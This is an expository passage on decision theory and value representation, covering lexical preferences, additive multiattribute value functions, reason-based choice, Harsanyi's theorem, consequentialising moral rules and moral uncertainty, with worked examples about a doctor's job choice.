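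Gambles bring the problem back. On this function, a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth ⅙, so if she maximised its expected value, she would give up a 10 per cent chance of an extra hour to get it. Suppose she would not, because she always prefers the gamble with more expected hours. Consider three outcomes:

- 21 hours and $100,000
- 20 hours and $200,000
- 20 hours and $100,000.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition requires that some gamble between the first and third outcomes be exactly as good as the second. But any chance of the first outcome gives her more expected hours than the second does, which makes the gamble better. With no chance of the first, she is left with the third, which is worse. No expected-utility function can therefore represent her preferences, even over these three outcomes.

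### Vectors and other ordered values

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that we can drop continuity if we replace single numbers with vectors (ordered lists of numbers). The doctor's vectors have two entries, expected hours and the expected utility of her salary. If $100,000 has a utility of 0 and $200,000 a utility of 1, the certain job with 20 hours and $200,000 has the vector (20, 1). A gamble that pays $100,000 either way, with a 10 per cent chance of 21 hours and a 90 per cent chance of 20, has the vector (20.1, 0). We compare the first entries, and look at the second only if the first are equal, so the doctor prefers the gamble.

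If we added five times the first entry to the second in every vector, the order would stay the same. Differences in the second entry are therefore meaningful only between options that tie on the first.

Aryal allows a more general kind of value, which can be a number, a vector or a member of any other ordered group, meaning a structure whose members we can add, subtract and compare. His construction starts with exchanges, such as giving up one job for another, and records them in a ledger where they can be added and subtracted. The agent's preferences determine which exchanges are favourable. Aryal proves that every way of assigning values that respects these preferences corresponds to exactly one map from the ledger.

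A set of continuous real-valued functions can represent her leaving law and the clarinet unranked, but it cannot represent her lexical judgements. A continuous function that never gives a worse job a higher number has to ignore salary, because even the smallest improvement in hours must outweigh any difference in pay. Every function in the set would therefore give two jobs with equal hours the same number, so the set could not represent her use of salary to break ties.

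### The price of never trading

Vectors can represent lexical preferences consistently, but under risk those preferences require choices that are hard to accept. The doctor would have to turn down an extra $100,000 a year to keep a one-in-a-million chance of one more hour a week with her family. Two real jobs will almost never offer exactly the same expected family time, so her salary would almost never affect her choice, although she says it matters to her.

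She might decide to ignore differences of less than a minute a week. Suppose job A pays $100,000, job B pays $110,000 but gives her 40 seconds less a week with her family than A, and job C pays $120,000 but gives her 80 seconds less than A. She prefers B to A and C to B, because the pay is better and the difference in time is too small to count. But she prefers A to C, because 80 seconds does count. Her preferences form a cycle, so neither numbers nor vectors can represent them.

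Absolute moral prohibitions and some policies for avoiding catastrophes face a similar difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha and DesRoches propose using lexical utilities to make the precautionary principle exact, so that avoiding a climate catastrophe, for example, could take priority over ordinary gains. Stefánsson objects that the theory is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. Defenders of the theory have replied, and even if the objection succeeds, the theory might still be useful to decision-makers with little information.

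An analyst can use small risks to check whether someone's judgement is lexical. If the doctor would accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing an hour a week with her family for an extra $100,000 a year, she is willing to trade time for money. A single function may then be enough, provided it assigns that hour a very high value.

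## Combining several considerations into one value

If the doctor is willing to trade one thing for another, her analyst still has to find out at what rate. To help her choose between a job in Boston and a better-paid one in Chicago, for example, the analyst must combine her scores for location with her judgements about salary and everything else that matters to her.

### Adding up the attributes

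Decision analysts call the considerations that matter to someone attributes. The usual way to combine them is an additive value function. The analyst scores each attribute from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

Smith and Dyer add salary and prestige to the doctor's problem. Her midvalues already give scores for salary. Suppose she also scores the prestige of each job, and the weights are 0.4 for location, 0.4 for salary and 0.2 for prestige.

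| | Weight | Boston job | Chicago job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Salary | 0.4 | 0.25 ($130,000) | 0.75 ($225,000) |
| Prestige | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| **Total value** | | **0.52** | **0.44** |

She should take the Boston job, although Chicago pays $95,000 more.

Adding the values of separate considerations saves an analyst a great deal of work. The textbook chapter *Separability* points out that ten yes-or-no considerations can combine in 1,024 ways. Without a rule for combining them, the analyst might need a number for every combination, but an additive function needs only ten numbers if the absence of each consideration counts as zero.

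The analyst also has to avoid counting anything twice. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a house buyer who cares about the view and the total cost. Maintenance is part of the total cost, so it should not be a separate attribute, unless the buyer would also take pride in telling friends how little the house costs to maintain.

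### When adding works

Someone making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich may prefer thick peanut butter when the jelly is thick and thin peanut butter when the jelly is thin. No additive function can represent this preference, because it would have to give thick peanut butter both a higher and a lower score than thin. Abbas describes a value function for the sandwich that multiplies terms for the bread, the peanut butter, the jelly and the ratio of peanut butter to jelly.

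The condition that fails here is mutual preferential independence. It requires that, for any group of attributes, the person's ranking of the possible combinations within the group be the same whatever levels the other attributes are fixed at.

Checking the attributes one at a time is not enough to show that an additive function can represent your preferences. In an example from *Separability*, you prefer a central flat of 50 square metres to a flat of 40 square metres at the beach if both cost £500 a month, but prefer the beach flat if both cost £400. You might still always prefer a larger flat to a smaller one that is otherwise the same. But an additive function cannot represent these preferences, because the central flat's combined score for size and location would have to be higher than the beach flat's at £500 and lower at £400, and in an additive function those scores do not depend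 on the rent.

Independence does not require value to be proportional to quantity. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot) describes someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. If the values of trousers and jackets added up like the lengths of rods, three more pairs of trousers would always be better than three more jackets. An additive value function can represent these preferences by giving the second three pairs of trousers less value than the first three.

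Abbas objects that an additive function cannot handle wealth and air, because the money needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left. His objection holds for the function he discusses, in which value rises linearly with each attribute. An additive function can avoid this problem if value rises steeply with air when air is scarce and levels off when it is plentiful, but it still wrongly counts money as valuable to someone with no air at all.

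Suppose someone's ranking of all combinations of the attributes is complete, transitive and continuous, and at least three attributes matter to her. Debreu proved in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) that an additive value function then represents the ranking if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the result for decision analysts in a 1976 textbook.

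With only two attributes, independence is too weak to guarantee an additive function, because it only requires that the ranking of each attribute's levels not depend on the other attribute. An additive function also requires double cancellation. If (a₁, b₁) is at least as good as (a₂, b₂), and (a₂, b₃) is at least as good as (a₃, b₁), then (a₁, b₃) must be at least as good as (a₃, b₂). Every additive function satisfies this condition, because the values of a₂ and b₁ cancel when we add the first two inequalities.

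On a rich enough domain, the additive function that represents a ranking is unique except for its zero and unit. *Separability* suggests that this answers the economists who said any increasing transformation of a utility function is as good as the original. It seems to give an interval scale from a ranking alone, without gambles or comparisons of improvements. But the scale is unique only among additive functions. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that if V is additive, e^V represents the same ranking as a product instead of a sum. The ranking does not determine which of the two, if either, shows how much better one option is than another.

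### What a weight means

The doctor's weight of 0.4 for salary means that a raise from $100,000 to $300,000 adds 0.4 to the value of a job. Location has the same weight, so she values this raise as much as moving from Ann Arbor to San Francisco.

Suppose that all her offers pay between $130,000 and $170,000, and the analyst gives these two salaries scores of 0 and 1. The new range covers a quarter of the old difference in value, so the weight on salary has to fall from 0.4 to 0.1, or to about 0.14 once we rescale the weights to add up to 1, even though the doctor cares about money as much as before. If the analyst left the weight at 0.4, a raise of $40,000 would count for as much as the move from Ann Arbor to San Francisco.

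Asking "How important is salary to you?" is therefore a poor way to find a weight, because the answer depends on which salaries are possible. According to Parnell and Trainor (2009), many analysts who do not know the theory set weights by importance alone. In a better method, called swing weighting, the doctor imagines a job that is worst on every attribute. She picks the attribute she would most like to raise to its best level, then compares the other improvements with that one.

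*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments on whether people adjust an attribute's weight to the range of its values, as they should. When people rated importance directly, the range did not affect their weights. Weights from swing weighting and explicit trade-offs grew with the range, but by less than the theory requires. Trade-offs also gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did, so even an analyst who asks about ranges may get different weights from different questions.

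### A halfway point that depends on the question

Even with suitable weights, an analyst can go wrong in scoring a single attribute. Smith and Dyer show how with a person who values lives according to the formula

v = q × √l × u(c).

Here q is the quality of her health, from 0 (comparable with death) to 1 (perfect health), l is the number of years she lives in that state, and u(c) is a positive number that rises with how much she consumes each year. The formula gives both her ranking of lives and her strength of preference, but the analyst does not know the formula.

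As long as every life lasts some time, the three attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Fixing one of them multiplies the value of every life by the same positive number, which does not change how she ranks the other two. An additive function must therefore exist, and we can find it by taking logarithms:

ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c).

To build the function, the analyst asks her which health quality q is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. She imagines that her years and consumption stay the same. Her value then rises in proportion to q, so she answers 0.60. But in the additive function, the halfway point is √0.2, or about 0.447, because ln q is then halfway between ln 0.2 and ln 1.

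Her answer was correct, but the analyst asked the wrong question. In an additive function derived from a ranking, the improvement from 0.2 to the halfway point must be worth the same sacrifice in another attribute as the improvement from there to 1. Suppose she has 50 years to live. She would give up 40 of them to go from 0.2 to 0.447, because 0.2 × √50 and 0.447 × √10 are both about 1.41. She would also give up 40 to go from 0.447 to 1, because 0.447 × √50 and 1 × √10 are both about 3.16. If the halfway point were 0.60, she would give up about 44 years for the first improvement and 32 for the second.

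If the analyst asks about years and consumption in the same way, she will get a weighted sum of q, √l and u(c), which can rank lives wrongly. The table compares four lives with equal consumption, so it omits u(c). The last column uses weights of 10 and 1, before any rescaling.

| Life | Health quality | Years | Her value, q × √l | Mistaken sum, 10q + √l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 49 | 2.8 | 11 |
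| B | 0.8 | 16 | 3.2 | 12 |
| C | 0.6 | 49 | 4.2 | 13 |
| D | 1.0 | 16 | 4.0 | 14 |

She prefers B to A and C to D. The sum ranks the first pair correctly but not the second, and no other weights would rank both correctly. In each pair, the healthier life has 0.4 more q and 3 less √l, so any weighted sum that ranks the healthier life higher in one pair also does so in the other.

### The condition behind the usual practice

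The simple question about halfway points would have worked if the attributes had also been difference independent. An attribute is difference independent of the others if a given improvement in it adds the same value whatever levels the others are fixed at. Health quality in the example is not difference independent, because raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 2.8 to the value of a 49-year life but only 1.6 to that of a 16-year life.

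Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, worked out when a function can represent both the ranking of options with several attributes and the ranking of improvements. As Smith and Dyer explain, an additive function does both if three conditions hold:

- The attributes are mutually preferentially independent.
- One of them is difference independent of the others.
- If x is better than y, and y is better than z, going from z to x is a bigger improvement than going from z to y.

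The analyst can then score each attribute separately. If difference independence fails, a weaker condition may still hold, in which the other attributes affect the size of improvements but not how they rank by size. Together with preferential independence, this condition allows either an additive or a multiplicative function. The person in the example meets the weaker condition because, however long she lives, going from 0.2 to 0.6 is as great an improvement for her as going from 0.6 to 1.

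An analyst could avoid assuming difference independence by always asking about trade-offs, but Smith and Dyer say almost nobody does because the questions are so hard. To find 0.447, the person would have to work out the halfway point and the 40 years at the same time. Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the method, and suspect that even there people may have answered the simpler question.

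Putting a price on each attribute does not avoid the need for difference independence either. Analysts who do this usually assume that the price of a better city is the same at every salary. Dyer points out that this requires both difference independence and a value that rises in a straight line with salary. The doctor's value for salary does not rise in a straight line. If we join her midvalues with straight lines, Chicago on $100,000 is as good for her as Ann Arbor on $118,000, but Chicago on $225,000 is as good as Ann Arbor on $270,000, so the price of living in Chicago rises from $18,000 to $45,000.

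The US Air Force study with 134 attributes shows how much can depend on this condition. The analysts had project teams agree on the shape of each attribute's curve, such as a straight line or an S, before assessing points on it. But a ranking does not determine these shapes, so the teams' choices made sense only as judgements about the size of improvements. The published study did not mention such judgements. Its results may still be right, because the attributes may have been difference independent.

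### Why the options are valued

An additive function can score a city the doctor has never considered, such as Seattle, if she can judge its climate, culture and distance from her family. But it does not explain why she chose those attributes, or what would happen if she started to care about something else.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) asks what an AI system would have to learn in order to learn human values. Sotala objects that a utility function treats preferences as black boxes, so it does not explain how values change or extend to new cases. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, however high. After the invention of the aeroplane, this rule would have let them forbid flights. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed right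 because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. Somebody who knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership to limited ownership could not have worked this out, because the preference does not include the reasons for it.

Nobody in an earlier century could have told an analyst how they ranked worlds with aeroplanes, even if a function over complete descriptions of the world would already have included those worlds. To predict that ranking, the analyst would have needed to know what people valued about owning land.

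### Preferences that depend on reasons

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, put reasons into the formal theory. They treat a reason as a proposition that is true of some options and false of others, such as "this policy leads to war". At any time, only some of these propositions motivate the agent. If M is the set of reasons that motivate her, she has a complete and transitive ranking of the options that depends on M. Two axioms connect the rankings she would have with different sets of reasons:

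1. If exactly the same motivating reasons are true of two options, she is indifferent between them.
2. If further reasons start to motivate her, but none of them is true of either of two options, her preference between those two does not change.

Dietrich and List consider the sets of reasons that could motivate a person. They prove that, if the reasons shared by any two of these sets also form such a set, the axioms hold exactly when a single "weighing relation" between combinations of reasons produces all her rankings. If M is the set that motivates her, and M(x) is the set of reasons in M that are true of x, she finds x at least as good as y exactly when the weighing relation ranks M(x) at least as high as M(y).

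Suppose a policymaker has to choose between invading an oil-producing country and investing in renewable energy. She ranks cheap oil without war above having neither cheap oil nor war, and she ranks both of these outcomes above cheap oil with war.

| What motivates her | Reasons true of invading | Reasons true of investing | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap oil | Cheap oil | None | Invading |
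| Cheap oil and war | Cheap oil, war | None | Investing |

She may have known from the start that an invasion would mean war. Her preference changes when war becomes a reason for her, perhaps because someone who lived through a war describes it to her, but her weighing relation stays the same.

If the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, and similar conditions hold, the theory also gives a numerical function W on combinations of reasons. Her utility for an option x is then u_M(x) = W(M(x)). Each set M of motivating reasons gives her a different utility function, but all of them come from the same W.

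In the simplest case, every reason has a fixed weight and W adds up the weights. Cheap oil might count for 2 and war for −5. The axioms do not require fixed weights, so whether a reason counts for or against an option may depend on which other reasons are present. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, give a condition that rules this out, which is that new reasons never change a preference between two options that share them. The ranking of two combinations then stays the same when we add the same reasons to both. This property resembles preferential independence, and the sandwich is a counterexample to both.

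*Quantified preference logic* (Osherson and Weinstein, 2012) also attaches a set of reasons to each preference. In its example, you care about lively conversation and about influencing policy. Dinner with both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney would be livelier than dinner with Obama alone, but would give you less chance to influence policy. You could prefer dinner with Obama alone when both reasons count, even if you would invite both men when only conversation counts.

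### Where reason-based preference runs out

The second axiom has apparent counterexamples. In one, someone prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. He then starts to care whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux, which makes him more sophisticated about food, so he now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so under the axiom his preference should not have changed. Dietrich and List answer that a second reason, "the food is sophisticated", must have begun to motivate him too. That is plausible here, but if a theorist can always add an unmentioned reason, the axiom rules out nothing, just as transitivity ruled out nothing when we could redescribe options freely.

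To make the theory testable, we have to say in advance which reasons can motivate a person, which situations make those reasons matter to her, or how she weighs them. One such assumption can be enough. For example, if at most three yes-or-no properties ever motivate her at once, she can sort options into at most eight levels of value. Finding nine levels would show that either the assumption or the theory is false.

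A defender of fixed preferences can also say that the policymaker only learned how bad war is. Dietrich and List reply that learning cannot explain every such change. To learn in this sense, an agent must update her probabilities by Bayes's rule, so she must already have given some probability to everything she later takes into account. She cannot have done that for something that had never occurred to her. This reply is stronger for people who come to notice something new than for the policymaker, who had thought about war before and may have underestimated how bad it is.

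The theory also does not guarantee that one function will fit all of someone's choices. Suppose a buyer chooses between two cars at a time and is motivated only by the features on which they differ. The options are a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. He might choose the Hummer over the Beetle for its size, the Beetle over the hybrid for its speed, and the hybrid over the Hummer for the environment. His choices form a cycle, although his ranking is transitive for each fixed set of reasons. *Reason-Based Choice and Context-Dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) develops the theory into a general framework for explaining choices that vary with the context.

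Dietrich and List leave open what makes a reason motivate someone. She might only need to be able to tell which options it is true of, or she might have to understand vividly what it involves, or pay attention to it. They also leave open whether deliberation can change how she weighs reasons as well as which reasons she considers. The theory can describe both the reasons she has and those she ought to have, but it does not supply them.

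The theory therefore answers only part of Sotala's objection. It explains how considering a new reason can change someone's preference, and it can rank a new option if her weighing relation already covers the reasons that apply to it. But her preferences determine the weighing relation only for combinations of reasons that some pair of options could bring into conflict. Before aeroplanes, no choice set a landowner's control of the sky against other people's freedom to fly across the country. If reasons had fixed weights and an analyst already knew the weight of each one, she could have added them up for this new combination. Otherwise she would have had to ask people to make a new judgement.

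## Moral judgements as value functions

So far the doctor has mostly judged what she wants for herself. Suppose a health ministry asks her how to divide a budget between clinics in two towns where she knows nobody. She can still judge that one division is morally better than another. If there are finitely many divisions and her comparisons are complete and transitive, a function can represent them, because the theorem does not depend on what the comparisons are about. But moral judgements often weigh one person's good against another's, and some forbid an act whatever its results, neither of which is easy to put into a function.

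### Ethical judgements in welfare economics

In 1938 the economist Abram Bergson proposed a function that gives a number to every way of allocating goods and work in a society. The numbers only rank these allocations, according to whatever ethical judgements someone puts into the function. Samuelson, who developed the idea in 1947, wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". In *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) point out that this made the function useless for deciding policy, because nobody had specified its shape.

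Many ethical opinions also depend on facts. The doctor might say that a higher national income is better, then change her mind on learning that the whole increase went to the rich. In 1967 Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic for someone if she would hold it whatever the facts were. An analyst can show that a judgement is not basic by finding facts that would make the doctor give it up, but can't prove that no such facts exist. A function of national income alone, based on the doctor's first answer, would misrepresent her views whenever the poor gained nothing.

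Bergson and Samuelson usually included in their function the judgement that a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. But most policies help some people and hurt others, and critics argued that we cannot rank them without comparing people's utilities. In 1976 the economists Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and separately Robert Parks, argued that without these comparisons the function would have to follow the same person's preferences whenever people's preferences conflict.

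Their proofs rely on the neutrality condition. If everyone's preferences between two allocations match their preferences between two others, the function must rank both pairs the same way. Suppose Ann and Bob each want only more money for themselves. Ann has $10,000 and Bob has $90,000, and we could change this to $20,000 and $80,000. The change helps Ann and hurts Bob, but so does a change from $80,000 for Ann and $20,000 for Bob to $90,000 and $10,000. If we approve of the first change because Ann is poor, neutrality requires us to approve of the second, and of every other change that helps Ann at Bob's expense. If we disapprove of the first, we must disapprove of them all. We can't call the first two allocations equally good either. By neutrality, $21,000 for Ann and $81,000 for Bob would also be as good as the original allocation, and therefore only as good as $20,000 and $80,000, even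 though both of them would have more money.

Samuelson called neutrality "gratuitous", and anyone who cares about poverty has a reason to reject it. Fleurbaey and Mongin describe a function that uses neither neutrality nor comparisons of utility. Suppose Ann and Bob share ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine. Ann has eight loaves and two bottles, which she finds exactly as good as four of each, or 0.4 of the total supply. Bob has the rest, which he finds exactly as good as six of each, or 0.6 of the supply. The value of the allocation is the lower of these fractions, 0.4.

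We can find the fractions from each person's own ranking alone, so we never have to ask whether Ann is happier than Bob. But comparing people by these fractions, and giving priority to whoever has the lowest, is an ethical judgement. Bergson objected only to the claim that we could compare people without ethical premises.

### Why Harsanyi's theorem adds utilities up

John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which Broome used to defend Bernoulli's hypothesis, leads to a much more specific function. Harsanyi stated the theorem in terms of preferences, and *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (Broome, 1987) reinterpreted it in terms of good. The theorem applies expected-utility theory to both each person's good and overall good, and connects the two through a premise called the ex ante Pareto principle.

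Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how these assumptions lead to addition. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a good outcome or a bad one, and compare two ways of tossing a coin:

- On heads both get the good outcome, and on tails both get the bad one.
- On heads only Ann gets the good outcome, and on tails only Bob does.

Either way, each of them has an even chance of the good outcome. The two tosses are therefore equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Let W be overall utility, with W = 0 when both get the bad outcome. Then

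½W(both) + ½ × 0 = ½W(only Ann) + ½W(only Bob),

so W(both) = W(only Ann) + W(only Bob). Similar reasoning about outcomes in between gives

W = a × u(Ann) + b × u(Bob),

where a and b are positive weights.

Someone who cares about equality could object to treating the two tosses as equally good, because the first always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off and the second never does. She might accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles.

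Even if we accept all the premises, the theorem does not establish utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing. The unit of Ann's utility is arbitrary, so we could multiply her utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten without changing the ranking. The weights therefore do not show whether Ann counts as much as Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. This principle makes sense only if we can say when Ann is as well off as Bob. Utilitarianism also requires utility to rise linearly with wellbeing, which follows from Bernoulli's hypothesis.

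Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had given no reason to accept this link between utility and wellbeing. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the word "wellbeing" may never have had a precise enough meaning for the objection to work. If we say one box is twice the size of another, we could mean twice the height, twice the volume or twice the area of one face. "Twice as great an improvement in wellbeing" may be just as unclear, in which case Harsanyi was free to make it precise using gambles. But Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism, and the reply does not help us compare Ann's wellbeing with Bob's.

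### A common unit for different people

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) propose comparing people's utilities by using a change in the world as a common unit. For example, the unit could be giving everybody another $1,000, if this raises each person's utility by 1 whatever they already have. They prove that a planner who relies on such a unit, and otherwise accepts the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice, must add up people's utilities. They do not claim that these utilities measure what people feel.

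But more than one unit may be available. If Ann and Bob each care only about their own income, we could use either another $1,000 for everyone or a doubling of everyone's income as the unit. The table shows the sum of their utilities in each unit for two income distributions.

| Common unit | $50,000 each | $20,000 for Ann, $90,000 for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Another $1,000 for everyone | 100 | 110 |
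| A doubling of everyone's income | 11.3 | 10.8 |

The unequal distribution is better with the first unit and the equal one is better with the second, although Ann's and Bob's preferences are the same in both rows. We could even use as the unit a change that gives Ann $500 and Bob $1,000, which would make each of Ann's dollars count twice as much as Bob's. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units are available, we need further economic or ethical considerations to choose between them. If people have a rich enough variety of preferences between gambles, the planner still has to choose a rule, but the only options are to add people's expected-utility functions, to add those functions after rescaling each to the same range, to multiply people's utilities together, or to use a simple combination of these.

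### Building rules into outcomes

A social welfare function ranks allocations, but many moral judgements are about acts. Most people think it would be wrong for a judge to convict an innocent man to prevent a riot, even if the riot would do more harm. This judgement seems to conflict with consequentialism, the view that an act is right exactly when its outcome is best. A consequentialist can reply that the unjust conviction is part of the outcome and makes it worse.

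The philosopher James Dreier described this as a general method in 1993. We count whatever features of acts a moral theory treats as relevant among the consequences, which philosophers call consequentialising the theory. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, and if the ban has no exceptions, avoiding broken promises takes lexical priority over everything else. If the theory requires each person to keep her own promises, the description of the outcome must also include who broke which promise. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) lists Dreier and Douglas Portmore, who defended the method in 2007, among those who think it works for all or nearly all moral theories.

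If they are right, consequentialism may be empty, because it would be compatible with any view about which acts are right. Brown argues that it has content. He treats an outcome as an entire possible world, including the act itself, and a moral theory as a rule that picks out the right choices from each finite set of worlds. One complete and transitive ranking of worlds can reproduce the rule's choices exactly when the rule meets three conditions:

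- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same alternatives, the same ones are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one alternative is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

Suppose the doctor and a colleague have each made a promise, but only one promise can be kept. If each person must keep her own promises, the doctor should choose the world where she keeps hers, and her colleague should choose the other. This violates agent neutrality, since no single ranking can rank each world above the other. Each person could be given a separate ranking, but Brown replies that there would then be no single good that everyone should maximise. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown and others that a consequentialist theory can include such constraints while keeping value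 the same for everyone. The dispute matters less to an analyst who only wants to represent the doctor's judgements about what she herself should do, because one ranking may be enough for that.

Moral dilemmas are hard to represent with a value function, even for a single agent. Suppose a doctor has promised two dying patients that she will be with each of them at noon. She can't keep both promises, so if breaking a promise is always wrong, everything she can do is wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one at the top, and consequentialism counts that option as right. The function can therefore rate all her options as terrible, but it can't represent them all as wrong. We could represent the dilemma by counting every option below some value as wrong, but then "right" would no longer mean "best".

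Brown argues that consequentialism rules out moral dilemmas even if the ranking of options is incomplete and neither broken promise is at least as good as the other. If nothing is better than an option, he says, it is one of the best, and a consequentialist has to permit it. He finds moral dilemmas implausible and counts this result in favour of consequentialism.

Theories that allow people to do less than the best can violate dominance. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much wellbeing as the best alternative. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80 units, the cut-off is 96 and only the first two are right. If we replace the best option with one that produces 60, the cut-off falls to 80, so the options that produce 100 and 80 are both right. The option that produces 80 has changed from wrong to right, even though the option that produces 100 is available in both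 cases and remains right. No fixed ranking can reproduce both results. We could redescribe the options, as with the guest who never takes the largest slice of cake, but the value of an outcome would then depend on what else was available.

### Which properties count, and why

Dietrich and List extended their theory of reasons to morality in 2017. They represent a moral theory by the properties that matter in each context and how those properties weigh against each other. In a consequentialist theory, only properties of the options themselves matter, such as how many people survive. In other theories, an option's relation to its context can also matter, such as whether it breaks an earlier promise or, as in the 80 per cent rule, falls more than a fifth short of the best alternative. That rule is easy to represent in this way, but it is not consequentialist under their definition. Dietrich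 and List also distinguish theories in which only one property matters from those in which several do, and theories in which the same properties always matter from those in which the relevant properties vary with the context.

Two theories can permit exactly the same acts on the basis of different properties, so we cannot always tell from someone's verdicts which theory she holds. In *What Would Lewis Do?*, Nolan (2021) argues on similar grounds that someone we can represent as maximising something need not be a consequentialist. Suppose a soldier climbs a hill and plants a flag because her captain ordered it. We can predict her action using a utility function that assigns a high value to the flag being there. But she wants it there because she has a duty to obey, and that duty does not depend on her wanting it there.

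### A ban on killing when the outcome is uncertain

Rules are harder to represent when an act's outcome is uncertain. Suppose the doctor thinks killing an innocent person is wrong, and an analyst wants a function that represents this judgement and also covers risky acts.

If the ban has lexical priority, no benefit can outweigh even a tiny increase in the chance of killing someone. The doctor could run somebody over on her way to work, so she has to stay at home if that makes her less likely to kill anyone. The same reasoning would forbid almost everything people do.

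A finite penalty avoids this result. Suppose killing someone is a million times as bad as curing a headache is good. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is then only a thousandth as bad as curing a headache is good, so the doctor may drive to work. But she may also kill someone for certain to cure 1,000,001 headaches. The ban should exclude such exchanges, and a larger finite penalty only raises the number of headaches required to justify the killing.

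Some people might accept a finite penalty if the benefit were saving lives. David Lewis, for example, rejected consequentialism "as everyday ethics" but thought consequences take precedence when the stakes are high enough. Nolan suggests that the most natural way to model this view is to assign weights to promises, duties and consequences and calculate expected utility. Someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the stakes cannot use this model.

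The analyst might instead forbid only acts with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing someone. Suppose an engineer wants to demolish two derelict buildings, and each has an independent 0.6 per cent chance of containing a squatter whom the demolition would kill. The rule permits each demolition on its own, but together they have about a 1.2 per cent chance of killing someone, so it forbids her to do both.

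If we apply the limit to each act separately, people can get round it by dividing a large risk into small ones. But the limit becomes far too strict if we apply it to everything a person does in her life. A surgeon with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a patient by mistake in each operation would exceed it with her 101st patient.

A defender could say that the ban covers only intentional killing, which would exempt the surgeon and the engineer. The problem would remain for a judge who intends to kill two prisoners by sentencing them to death, and who may think that each has a 0.6 per cent chance of being innocent. The chance of killing an innocent person is again below the limit for each sentence and above it for the two together. Nolan reports that philosophers disagree about how much trouble decision theory causes for non-consequentialists. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006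 that the problem is very serious, while Mark Colyvan and colleagues were more optimistic in 2010.

### Not knowing which ranking is right

The doctor may also be unsure what is morally better even when she knows all the relevant facts. In an example from Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021), Raphael has one pill, which he can give to Martha, a woman with a mild headache, or Baldwin, a donkey in much worse pain. It is better to help Martha on a speciesist view, but Baldwin on a non-speciesist view.

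Riedener argues that Raphael should evaluate each option by its expected value, weighting its value on each view by the probability that the view is correct. This rule resembles Broome's Desire-as-Expectation thesis, except that the values come from rival theories, which may not share a scale. Suppose Raphael gives the speciesist view a probability of 0.8.

| | Value on the speciesist view | Value on the non-speciesist view | Expected value |
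|---|---|---|---|
| Help Martha | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help Baldwin | 0 | 10 | 2 |

With these numbers he should help Baldwin. But if we divide the non-speciesist values by ten, the expected values become 0.82 for helping Martha and 0.2 for helping Baldwin, so he should help Martha. Dividing by ten makes no difference within the non-speciesist view, since it only changes the unit. We can therefore apply the rule only if we can compare the size of an improvement under one view with the size of an improvement under the other. Some philosophers doubt that we can. Edward Gracely, whom Riedener quotes, called such comparisons "essentially meaningless".

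Riedener's argument for the rule has the same structure as Harsanyi's theorem, with theories of value in place of people. Riedener assumes that each theory's ranking of prospects satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the overall ranking, which takes Raphael's uncertainty into account, satisfies them too. He also assumes a Pareto condition, which states that if one prospect is at least as good as another on every theory Raphael takes seriously, and better on at least one, it is better overall. The overall ranking must then follow a weighted sum of the values on each theory.

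As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights need interpreting, because each one combines a probability with a choice of unit. If Raphael thought the two views equally likely, and we divided the non-speciesist values in the table by four, the expected values would be 0.625 and 1.25, so helping Baldwin would still be twice as good as helping Martha. We cannot tell from the overall ranking alone whether he finds the non-speciesist view improbable or thinks that less is at stake if it is true. The same problem arose with the doctor's bets on her grant. Riedener deals with probabilities in a separate theorem.

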